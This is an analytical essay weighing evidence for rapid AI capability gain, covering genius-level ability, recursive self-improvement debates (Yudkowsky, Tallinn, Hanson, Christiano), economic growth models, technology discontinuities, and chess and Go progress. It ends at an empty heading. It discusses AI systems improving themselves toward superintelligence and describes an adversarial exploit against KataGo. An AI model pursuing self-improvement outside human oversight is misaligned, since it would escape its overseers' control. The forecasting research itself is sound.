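The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* gives the most direct argument that small differences in ability near the top of the human range produce large differences in achievement. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Albert Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived E=mc². According to the essay, he was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections, yet he achieved far more.

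The physical difference was presumably small too. Einstein's brain did not need three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor's. From this the essay infers that small changes in a mind near Einstein's level can greatly increase what it can do, and that AI capabilities may therefore "cascade" there. A footnote rules out the idea that Einstein succeeded mainly by making himself smarter, so the argument involves no feedback loop. The essay offers two possible mechanisms: either learning speeds up around genius level, or human brains gain more from small changes than today's AI models do. Only the first would be a cascade in the strict sense, since the second is just a steep rise in capability.

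#### Credit goes to whoever is first

One reader asked whether capability really rises faster at genius level, or whether a small lead at the frontier is enough to make one person's achievements far exceed everyone else's. Suppose Einstein needs four years to solve a problem and a rival needs five. Einstein publishes first and gets the credit. If this happens with five problems, Einstein has five famous discoveries and the rival has none, although Einstein worked only 25 per cent faster.

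This fits special relativity fairly well, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics, but it fits light quanta less well. Max Planck had found the right formula for a hot body's radiation, but he had not drawn Einstein's conclusion about light. Robert Millikan's experiments later confirmed Einstein's predictions, yet in 1917 Millikan still insisted that the theory had no basis. Most of the doubts ended only in 1923, according to the essay. If physicists needed 18 years to accept the idea, it is hard to believe that several were about to publish it.

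#### Choosing the winner after the race

We know about Einstein because he succeeded. If 1,000 equally able physicists each had a one in 1,000 chance of making a revolutionary discovery, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would succeed. People would then look for something special about the successful physicist's brain, even though only luck separated that physicist from the others.

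Luck probably doesn't fully explain why Einstein made several great discoveries in one year. If a physicist had a one in 1,000 chance of making each discovery, and the discoveries were independent, the chance of making two would be one in a million. Einstein was a patent clerk at the time, so he had no established reputation to help him. The discoveries were not fully independent, since E=mc² follows from special relativity, but Einstein probably had some unusual ability.

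It is hard to know how large his advantage was. The essay illustrates it by comparing a brain 6.4 standard deviations above average with one 5.4 above. On a bell curve, about one person in 13 billion reaches the higher level and one in 30 million the lower. With about 1.6 billion people alive in 1905, we should expect about 50 at or above the lower level and probably none at the higher.

But no test can measure such levels reliably. Even the most able cohort in the precocious youth study, which Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed for ten years, consisted of people in the top one in 10,000. A person 5.4 standard deviations above average would be about 3,000 times as rare. Another reader doubted that intelligence follows a bell curve so far out. If extreme minds are more common than the bell curve implies, Einstein may have been far ahead of the next-best physicist, and his achievements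 could be explained without a steep slope.

#### A different kind of mind

Another possibility is that Einstein's brain was unusually well suited to abstract physics, while evolution had left most people's brains poorly suited to it. A reader who proposed this explanation cited savant syndrome, in which people have one extraordinary skill, as a sign that small differences in a brain can greatly improve a narrow ability. The explanation resembles Christiano's account of the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

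In support, someone else added that von Neumann, a mathematician who also helped found game theory and modern computing, apparently envied Einstein's intuition for physics, and that Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. People with less extreme abilities specialise in similar ways. Park (2007) reported that the balance between mathematical and verbal ability at age 12 helped predict whether precocious children later did creative work in science or the humanities.

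If Einstein's advantage came from having a brain well suited to physics, a similar jump is less likely in AI, because developers already work hard to make their systems good at mathematics and science. The essay replies that other top physicists should also have had brains well suited to physics, so it would be surprising if this alone put Einstein so far ahead of them.

Another mind as able as Einstein's might achieve less than he did. One critic argued that if that level of ability were enough, a world of eight billion people should have produced many more breakthroughs like his, and that the easier discoveries are probably gone. If so, harder problems would offset much of the benefit of a slightly better mind. Another reader replied that discoveries also depend on creativity and a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, which may still be rare. In that case, an AI that combined high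 ability with unusual research habits could find a good deal that people have missed.

### Why did human intelligence stop where it did?

If small changes to a brain can produce an Einstein, we might expect natural selection to have made such people common. One reason it did not may be that greater intelligence has drawbacks unrelated to how well a mind can think.

A larger brain needs more energy. This need is hardest to meet in early childhood, when the brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy than in adulthood and the child depends on others for food. A larger head at birth also makes labour more dangerous. Human babies are born with brains less than a third of their adult size, so most of the growth happens after birth. Slow growth gives a child time to learn, but it delays reproduction, raises the risk of dying before having children, and leaves parents supporting several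 children at once.

These biological constraints would not limit a machine in the same way. Computers need electricity, but a company can buy more of it. Childbirth does not limit a computer's size, and a new system does not need 15 years to grow up. If such constraints stopped human intelligence from rising, engineers could build more intelligent machines without facing them.

Diminishing returns would be a stronger reason to doubt a cascade. Perhaps each increase in brain size or complexity improved thinking less than the one before, until even a small drawback outweighed the benefit. Machines might then face the same problem, unless their designs differed enough from a brain's.

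Comparisons among people count against simple versions of both explanations. Brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence test scores, so exceptional thinkers do not need exceptionally large heads. The drawbacks of a large brain therefore cannot alone explain why everyone else does not think as well. Scientific achievement keeps rising with test scores even within the top 1 per cent, so the benefits of better thinking do not run out near the human average.

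A third explanation is that better abstract thinking did not lead to more surviving children. A forager able to work out relativity would have had little use for it. Science is only about 400 years old, or some 16 generations, so natural selection has had very little time to favour people who are good at it. The essay on genius also suggests, as a plausible but far from certain possibility, that unusually reflective people had fewer children, and that evolution therefore added traits that limit intelligence in most of us.

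The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggests that humans may be "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Yudkowsky similarly argues that humans are near the bottom of the range of intelligence where science is possible. Both arguments give us a reason to expect that minds could be much smarter than ours, but we can't infer from them how hard the next improvement is.

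### A mind well above von Neumann's

In a 2021 written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, Yudkowsky said that a mind well above von Neumann's level is "clearly enough" to start a runaway.

Yudkowsky also thought that von Neumann could "very likely" improve himself to superintelligence if he could think at high speed, read his own source code and try out modified versions of himself. He was less certain about lower levels of ability, but thought that people noticeably less clever than von Neumann might manage it, as might an AI that was in some sense less intelligent than a human but whose parts were easier to test separately. He stressed that his uncertainty was not evidence that an AI would need to be far above human level to do this.

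This claim depends heavily on the advantages Yudkowsky imagined for von Neumann. The real von Neumann could not inspect his neurons, run thousands of experiments on copies of himself or speed up his thoughts, so his life provides very little evidence about what would happen if he could. The claim rests on Yudkowsky's view of how a mind with these powers would develop. An opponent could accept that von Neumann was as brilliant as Yudkowsky thinks and still expect each improvement to be harder than the last.

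Tallinn compared the process to a slide that leads to an edge, followed by a fall. On the slide, developers get large gains from changes such as more training or more parallel computing. At the edge, a system can keep improving until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky accepted that the slide could last months or even a couple of years, but did not expect the fall to take years. He treated claims about the slide and the fall as separate, so fast gains from more computing power would not by themselves show that a system had reached the edge.

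Tallinn replied that the human genome limits how sharp the edge can be. If humans are right at the edge, as Yudkowsky's picture implies, and a tiny change could send a mind over it, evolution might have been expected to make much of that change by favouring a superintelligence that aimed to make as many copies of itself as possible. But our species stayed where it was for at least 10,000 generations and had to accumulate enough knowledge to start building minds itself. Tallinn also thought that the years AI had spent on the slide suggested it was not too steep, though he admitted that many other factors could confuse the comparison.

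Yudkowsky roughly agreed that evolution's failure to go further was "a hint or a gentle caution". He suggested that humans may not have got far enough past the threshold before larger brains stopped being an advantage, or that the people who invented science may have kept too little of its value for themselves. He also suggested that humans may be crossing the threshold now, by building AI. He added that engineers can take routes that evolution could not, and gave the language model GPT-3 as an example.

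Tallinn's argument works better against a very steep slope than against a runaway loop. Natural selection has produced a huge variety of human brains, and none of the small differences among them gave rise to a mind that left everyone else behind for good. But even the most gifted people had to work with the brains they were born with. An AI that matched von Neumann at research, had the powers Yudkowsky imagined for him, and still improved only slowly would be far stronger evidence against the loop.

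## How often has technology jumped or sped up?

The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas doubling once took centuries. Human brains have hardly changed in the last 10,000 years, so progress can speed up enormously without better brains. The history of economic growth, inventions and research gives some idea of how often such speedups happen and whether one improvement usually leads to more. This history is better evidence about feedback loops than about the steep slope, because it concerns societies and their tools rather than small changes in a mind.

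### Hanson's growth modes

World product is the value of everything people produce in a year. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, put together estimates of it for the last two million years. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so the early figures are estimates of population. In the version revised in 2000, he found that three periods of exponential growth fit the series well. He added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier period, though brain size is not an economic quantity.

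| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million years ago | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson then considered a fourth economic mode that grows faster than industry by one of the same three factors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He thought a shift to such a mode was likely within a century, if faster modes are possible.

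The three answers depend on the choice of model, so their closeness doesn't make them precise. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, and gives a next doubling time of anywhere between 0.05 and 4 years. The longest of all these estimates is more than 150 times the shortest. Hanson's own headline figure also changed, from a range of one month to four years in a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, to days in the abstract of a later version of the paper.

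He tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry at 2060 rather than 2020.

That model has not matched later growth well. It implies that farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so the economy should double about every 13 years around that date. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Hanson had attributed the gap between the 6.3-year figure and the slower growth of his own time to the world being in the middle of a long transition, but growth has not moved towards the faster rate.

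Hanson's account of how a new growth mode begins is useful even if one doubts his dates. A fast-growing activity starts as a tiny part of the economy. Most such activities slow down when the size of the rest of the economy limits them, but very rarely one reorganises the rest and sets the growth rate for the whole economy. Hanson suggests that science was the most recent activity to do this. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double.

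This suggests that people could see a new mode coming. In Hanson's illustration of a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4 per cent of its usual value in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. The warning lasts several years because he assumes that the new mode would need the products of the old one, as industry needed farming. If the new mode could replace the old economy outright, the change would be more sudden.

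### One accelerating curve

The rival reading of the same history is that growth sped up continuously, without separate modes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that the growth rate of the human population had risen in proportion to the population's size. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. If the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives an infinite population by a definite date. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

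Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted such a curve to population in 1960, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The economist David Roodman revived the idea in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), using world product and better statistics. His model lets random shocks such as plagues feed into later growth, so it describes a range of possible histories. He estimated that when the economy is 1 per cent larger, its growth rate is about 0.55 per cent higher. This makes φ equal to 1.55 in the equation dA/dt = c·A^φ, which is the accelerating case. Each doubling of the economy takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The model's median date for output to become infinite is 2047.

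Roodman does not believe in the infinity, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that some kind of explosion or collapse is easier to explain than permanent steady growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, shows why with a simple example.

Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in a generation. It uses the output to add one unit to each of the first three. If technology stays the same, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. But if technology doubles as well, the economy gets twice as much from twice the inputs, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, every stock can grow by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Three times the inputs with three times the technology give nine times the output, or 36. Growth speeds up from fourfold to ninefold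 because everybody can use the same idea at once.

The model fits most of the record but fails around the nineteenth century, the period that matters most for telling a smooth curve from a jump. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual world product in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, even when he included the earlier data in the fit. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

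#### The data are largely guesses

Both readings rely on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reported that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found very little evidence that growth was hyperbolic before modern times. Growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that may have been a single transition.

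The most widely used population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) shows in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that their only early evidence for Burma was a count of houses in 1783, yet they gave population figures for it back to 400 BC. They assigned 35 per cent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also defended their world total for AD 1 by saying that it fitted better on an exponentially rising curve.

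This is a particular problem for Hanson, because his farming-era figures also go back to the atlas. If its compilers smoothed their guesses towards a constant growth rate, that may partly explain why growth in his farming mode looks steady. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for AD 1 were probably too unreliable to show acceleration. He thought this gave people little reason to change their views, and that a single noisy acceleration is the simpler hypothesis. It needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of exponentials, and it fits the period since 1500 better. He also explained how smooth growth could look like a jump. If an automated sector grows by 50 per cent a year, it adds only half a percentage point to total growth when it makes up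 1 per cent of the economy, but 5 points when it makes up 10 per cent.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, but pointed out that this does not rule out an explosion. If the next growth mode doubles the economy every few weeks, and the one after that is again a hundred times faster, the series heads towards infinity just as a hyperbola does. An explosion is also possible without Kremer's exact proportion. In Roodman's equation, the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage whenever the economy gets 1 per cent larger, and the curve becomes vertical if that percentage is even slightly above zero.

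The safest conclusion from two million years of estimates is therefore that the growth rate has risen enormously at least once, and probably at least twice. Whether better minds would raise it again depends on what caused those increases, which the curves don't show.

### Jumps in single technologies

The research group AI Impacts used records of bridges, ships and explosives, which are much better than records of ancient populations, to find out how often progress jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

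Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year when it reached 600, and five years later it reached 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted a jump as large if it was at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new figure was a real departure from it.

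The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them. These jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and accounted for about 14 per cent of progress in an average trend.

A jump of many years' progress can be quite a small improvement. The Eiffel Tower was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument, but AI Impacts counts it as a jump of about 10,000 years because the record had risen so slowly since the pyramids.

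A technology may also jump on one measure but not on another. The first nuclear weapons, which depended on a chain reaction like the one in Fermi's pile, increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were more cost-effective explosives.

#### A discovery that set off others

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are the best case to compare with a cascade. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986, researchers found that a copper oxide containing lanthanum and barium superconducts at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, a new record. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 26 years of progress at the earlier rate.

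After the discovery, other researchers knew where to look. In 1987 a different copper oxide, containing yttrium, reached about 93 degrees. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 140 years. Soon afterwards a third family of copper oxides produced a further jump, equal to ten years of progress, and the average rate of progress rose to 5.7 degrees a year.

So one discovery led to others, including a much larger one. But after the record at ordinary pressure reached about 135 degrees in the early 1990s, it hardly rose for three decades. Researchers had found a new class of materials, and once they had tried its most promising members, that class didn't help them find the next one.

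Most of the jumps in the study did not start even a short run of this kind. A few led to lasting increases in the rate of progress, but these were one-time increases rather than self-sustaining accelerations. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, and after the first jet-propelled cars it rose by 164 miles per hour each year. After the invention of printing, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104.

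#### What the jumps say about AI

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, often because somebody had suggested a famous invention. It found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, and would presumably have found fewer if it had picked trends at random. The figure is therefore something like an upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. The limit is loose because the researchers followed some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps before or after.

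The study also found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, but in none of the six trends in how well a product did its job. Capability across many tasks is more like how well a product does its job. Six trends are very few, but they give some reason to expect a mind's overall performance to change more smoothly than any one of its parts.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI with general human-level ability), AI Impacts says no argument has convinced it that large jumps are more likely in AI than in technology generally, where they are very rare. It considers the question open. Someone who expects a threshold can reasonably answer that ships and bridges are poor models for minds, but then they can't cite the history of technology, including nuclear weapons, to support their own view.

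### More researchers for every doubling

Progress can stay steady even as it gets harder, if people keep putting more effort into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) checks for this by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working to improve it, a ratio called research productivity.

Their main example is Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth rate has stayed about the same, so research productivity has fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at 6.8 per cent a year.

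Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s there was time for about 21 doublings. For the workforce to grow 18-fold over that period, each doubling must have needed about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before, a modest but steady rise in difficulty.

Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in farming and medicine. Research into better seeds grew many times over while crop yields kept rising at about the same pace, and companies put far more research into each new drug than before. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity.

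This is strong evidence against the idea that improvements in technology normally make the next ones easier. It is still compatible with Roodman's accelerating economy, because total progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if a growing economy pays for more researchers faster than the difficulty rises. A runaway loop also depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

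#### Is doubling the right yardstick?

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues expect too much of researchers, and finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 21 doublings, a chip has about two million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds about two million times as many as the first did. If that takes 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

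Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and which one is useful depends on what people do with the chips. If every doubling of transistors brings the same benefit, then progress should be measured in doublings, and research has become less productive.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studied total factor productivity, which is how much a whole economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In the usual theory, it rises by a constant percentage. The paper found strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by a constant amount instead.

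Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year. Its growth rate is 2 per cent at first, but only 1 per cent by the time it reaches 200. With a fixed number of researchers, the measure that Bloom and colleagues use would show research productivity falling by half, even though each researcher was contributing as much as before. Part of the decline they report for the economy could therefore come from how they measure it. The choice of measure would not explain the whole decline, because the number of researchers has grown a great deal and the yearly gains have not.

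Additive growth is no better evidence for a cascade. If each step is the same size however advanced the economy already is, earlier improvements are not making later ones larger. The exceptions are a few turning points, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) estimates that the steps became larger. This again looks like steady progress with rare changes of pace.

### Why tools for thought did not run away

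Writing, printing and computers are the closest historical examples of improvements in thinking itself. Each helped people do research, and research led to better versions of all three. If this kind of feedback loop easily caused runaway progress, it should have done so already.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart tried to build the loop. In a 1962 report for the Stanford Research Institute, he proposed using computers to increase people's ability to deal with complex problems. To show how heavily thinking depends on simple tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and demonstrated how slow writing became. He suggested that if all pencils were like that, people would write less and organise their thoughts differently.

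Engelbart's group used its own tools to build better ones, a strategy he called bootstrapping. In 1968 he demonstrated the computer mouse, on-screen editing, linked documents and shared work over a video connection. These ideas changed how nearly everyone uses computers. But other organisations did most of the later development, and his laboratory lost its funding in the 1970s.

In their 2008 debate, Hanson used this history to argue against Yudkowsky. He imagined a company that makes tools for making better tools, keeps them to itself, and eventually outgrows the rest of the economy. Engelbart's laboratory was about as close to that as any real project had come. It had able people, a good idea of what computers could do, and an explicit plan to improve its own methods, but it did not get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that no small group could improve enough tools alone, because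 a useful tool depends on so many others made by so many other people.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was never closed. A mouse lets a programmer edit text faster, but the programmer's brain still has to decide what to write, and the mouse doesn't improve the brain. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would improve the part that makes those decisions.

A feedback loop can exist and still die out because its k is too low. If a tool makes a research group 10 per cent better at its work, and that improvement leads to a further gain of 3 per cent, k is 0.3 and the whole chain of gains adds up to only about 14 per cent. To improve further, the group needs new ideas from elsewhere.

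Chip design is a real example of a feedback loop, because engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. The figures from Bloom and colleagues already include the effect of that help. If the help had grown faster than the difficulty of the work, each doubling would have needed fewer people than the last. Instead, each needed about 15 per cent more, so the loop was too weak to sustain Moore's law without adding people.

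Yudkowsky's reply explains this result well. Chips became millions of times better while the engineers' brains stayed the same, and each new engineer still needed some 20 years to grow up and go to school. The history of tools is therefore weak evidence about a loop in which the designer also improves, and it provides no positive evidence that such a loop would run away.

A weaker form of Hanson's point about dependence also withstands the reply. A self-improving AI might still need faster chips, new data and the results of slow experiments. If only its thinking improved, these other needs would eventually hold it back, much as unchanged brains held back Engelbart's group. How far it could get before then depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. Yudkowsky expects that share to be very large, whereas Hanson sees thinking as one input among many.

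## What happened after machines passed the best humans at a task?

Computers have already passed the best humans at chess, Go and several other tasks, so we can check whether their progress sped up when they did. Chess mainly tests the steep slope, because human programmers made the improvements. Go also tests the feedback loop, because one Go program, AlphaGo Zero, created its own training material, which got better as the program did.

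### Chess programs kept climbing

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Winning a six-game match does not prove a player is stronger overall, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings instead. By that measure, computers passed the best human in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902. Kasparov's best rating was 2,851, and no human had gone above 2,882 by 2020.

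The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which had programs play thousands of games against one another. These are the best programs at the end of selected years:

| Year | Program | Rating | Average yearly gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6 | 2,418 | 61 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 54 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 | 48 |
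| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3,586 | 4 |

Progress in computer chess did not speed up after 2006. Almost half of the gain between 2006 and 2020 came in 2008, when a much stronger version of Rybka and faster computers entered the rating list together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that this jump was worth only about four years of ordinary progress, and that there was no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. From the end of 2008 to the end of 2020, the best rating rose by 28 points a year, about half the rate before computers passed the best human.

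Some of this slowdown comes from how the association ran its tests. From 2008 to 2016 it tested the top programs on the same type of computer, and the best rating rose by only 16 points a year. After it switched to a faster machine in 2017, the best rating rose by 43 points a year until 2021. The strongest programs also draw most of their games against each other, which makes it harder for a better one to earn a higher rating.

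The association stopped publishing its list at the end of 2023, but other testers have continued. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, reduces draws by starting games from positions that favour White. In his late November 2026 list, White won 14,243 of 39,000 games and Black won 41. The program Stockfish rose from 3,811 points in its June 2023 version to 3,875 in its January 2026 version, about 25 points a year. It then gained another 45 points in ten months.

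That is a recent speed-up, but it came 20 years after computers passed the best human, and each rating has a margin of error of up to nine points. Pohl's numbers also can't be compared with the Swedish ones. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings stopped making sense once programs became superhuman.

Better software accounts for much of the long climb. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would be rated about 3,000 on a 1997 home computer, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware. The best program on the 1997 list was rated 2,418. The two sets of ratings may not match exactly, but the gap suggests that a home computer could have beaten Kasparov in 1997 if anyone had known how to program it. The essay estimates that the hardware was good enough even earlier, in 1994.

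This gives some support for a steep slope, since better designs brought large gains without better hardware. But programmers took many years to find those designs, and finding one did not suddenly lead to many others.

There is no sign in chess that improvements start to have larger effects just above the level of the best human. Every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so growth in Elo can look steady while the odds grow exponentially. But the odds were already growing exponentially when programs were weaker than people, and they grew more slowly afterwards.

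Results against the champion did change quickly. A program rated 200 points below its opponent should score about 24 per cent, and one rated 200 points above should score 76 per cent. A program gaining 50 points a year goes from 24 to 76 per cent in eight years, and reaches 91 per cent four years later. This threshold effect in who wins requires no change in the pace of improvement.

### A feedback loop that levelled off

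Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. The AI company DeepMind's early AlphaGo programs learned partly from games between human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned from only the rules and games against itself.

The program begins with a neural network whose settings are random. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, both of which are useless at first.

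Before each move, the program searches ahead by trying out possible continuations. It concentrates on the moves the network prefers and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The program may find that A loses a large group of stones a few moves later, and then spend most of the search on B. It usually chooses a better move than the network's first choice.

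The program plays both sides of a full game in this way, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and which player won. The next time a similar position comes up, the network suggests B straight away, so the search can spend its time examining the replies to B instead of A. The search then finds even better moves, which become the next training data.

This is a real feedback loop, and it worked quickly. After 19 hours, the program had learned the basics of capturing stones and holding territory. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

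DeepMind (2017) also trained a larger version for 40 days. It compared the program's progress with its earlier programs:

| Training time | Level reached | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | about 3,700 |
| 21 days | the version that beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017 | about 4,800 |
| 40 days | the final AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

The program gained about 60 points a day between the third day and the 21st, and about 20 points a day after that. It was already better than the best humans by then, and the loop kept improving it well past their level, but more and more slowly.

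One likely reason is the size of the network. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method, to train programs for two simpler games until they stopped improving. The final Elo rating rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters in the network, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points. AlphaGo Zero's training loop could improve the network's play, but engineers had to enlarge the network themselves.

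Computing power imposes a similar limit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that Elo in such games rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, even when developers choose the best network size for each amount of computing power. A program trained on the same computers throughout should therefore gain as much Elo between the tenth day and the hundredth as between the first and the tenth.

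A game can also run out of room for improvement. In Hex, two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Andy Jones trained a program to almost perfect play on a nine-by-nine board in about three hours with a single graphics card, and more training could not have helped much (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021). The time needed to reach this level grew roughly exponentially with the size of the board, so a Go board leaves far more room for improvement, though nobody knows how close AlphaGo Zero came to perfect play.

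AlphaGo Zero therefore supports part of each side's view. It shows that a loop can take a system from random moves to far above the best humans in weeks, without stalling at the human level. In a published discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that AI systems would improve AI "extremely fast" if the process resembled AlphaZero. But AlphaGo Zero's cascade was local, because the gains shrank once the network had learned most of what it could.

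The loop also had the unusual advantage that each game ended with a winner, so the program could easily check whether its play had worked, millions of times. A system that tried to improve its own research methods would have to wait for experiments, and the results might be unclear. But it could also change its learning method or get a larger network, which AlphaGo Zero could not, so it might keep improving after the point where AlphaGo Zero levelled off.

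#### Superhuman programs with human weaknesses

A program with a very high rating can still be weak in some positions. Researchers found they could beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by letting it surround a group of stones and then surrounding its stones. KataGo often did not defend its stones until it was too late. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, used this method to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program.

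Good human players would have seen the attack coming. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and nothing in that training led its copies to try such odd moves. An Elo rating averages a program's results over the opponents it has played, so it can rise steadily while a serious weakness remains. If a self-improving AI has a similar blind spot in its research, more training on its own work may not reveal it.

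### Was AlphaGo a jump?

In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. Five months later, it beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this leap with the 20 years programs took to go from losing to children who gave them large handicaps to beating the champion.

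Christiano guessed that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Before AlphaGo, Go programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points ahead of the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took five, which put the program 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years because it played on better hardware, and some more because games between similar programs exaggerate differences in rating. In the other direction, he thought his method understated part of the earlier leap to Lee Sedol's level.

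Christiano had started the conversation with an estimate of five or six years. At one point he measured progress in stones, a traditional unit of Go strength based on how many extra stones the weaker player needs for an even game. Yudkowsky suspected somebody had picked this unit afterwards because it made the leap look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using a stone to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before anyone knew what AlphaGo would do.

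Even ten years is a large jump, but Christiano and Yudkowsky explain it differently. Christiano says that few people had invested much in Go programs, so a well-funded team could find large gains that others had missed. He expects fewer such surprises in a large industry where many companies are looking for the same improvements. Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did not need a large industry behind it to do something new.

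AlphaGo fits Christiano's explanation better than a general rule that progress jumps above human level. DeepMind was new to Go and put far more engineering into the problem than anyone before it, and the leap began when the programs were still weaker than the best humans. But the jump also weakens any claim that past trends can rule out sudden progress. Someone who extended the earlier trend in 2014 would have expected a program as strong as AlphaGo Zero around 2028.

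### How wide is the human range?

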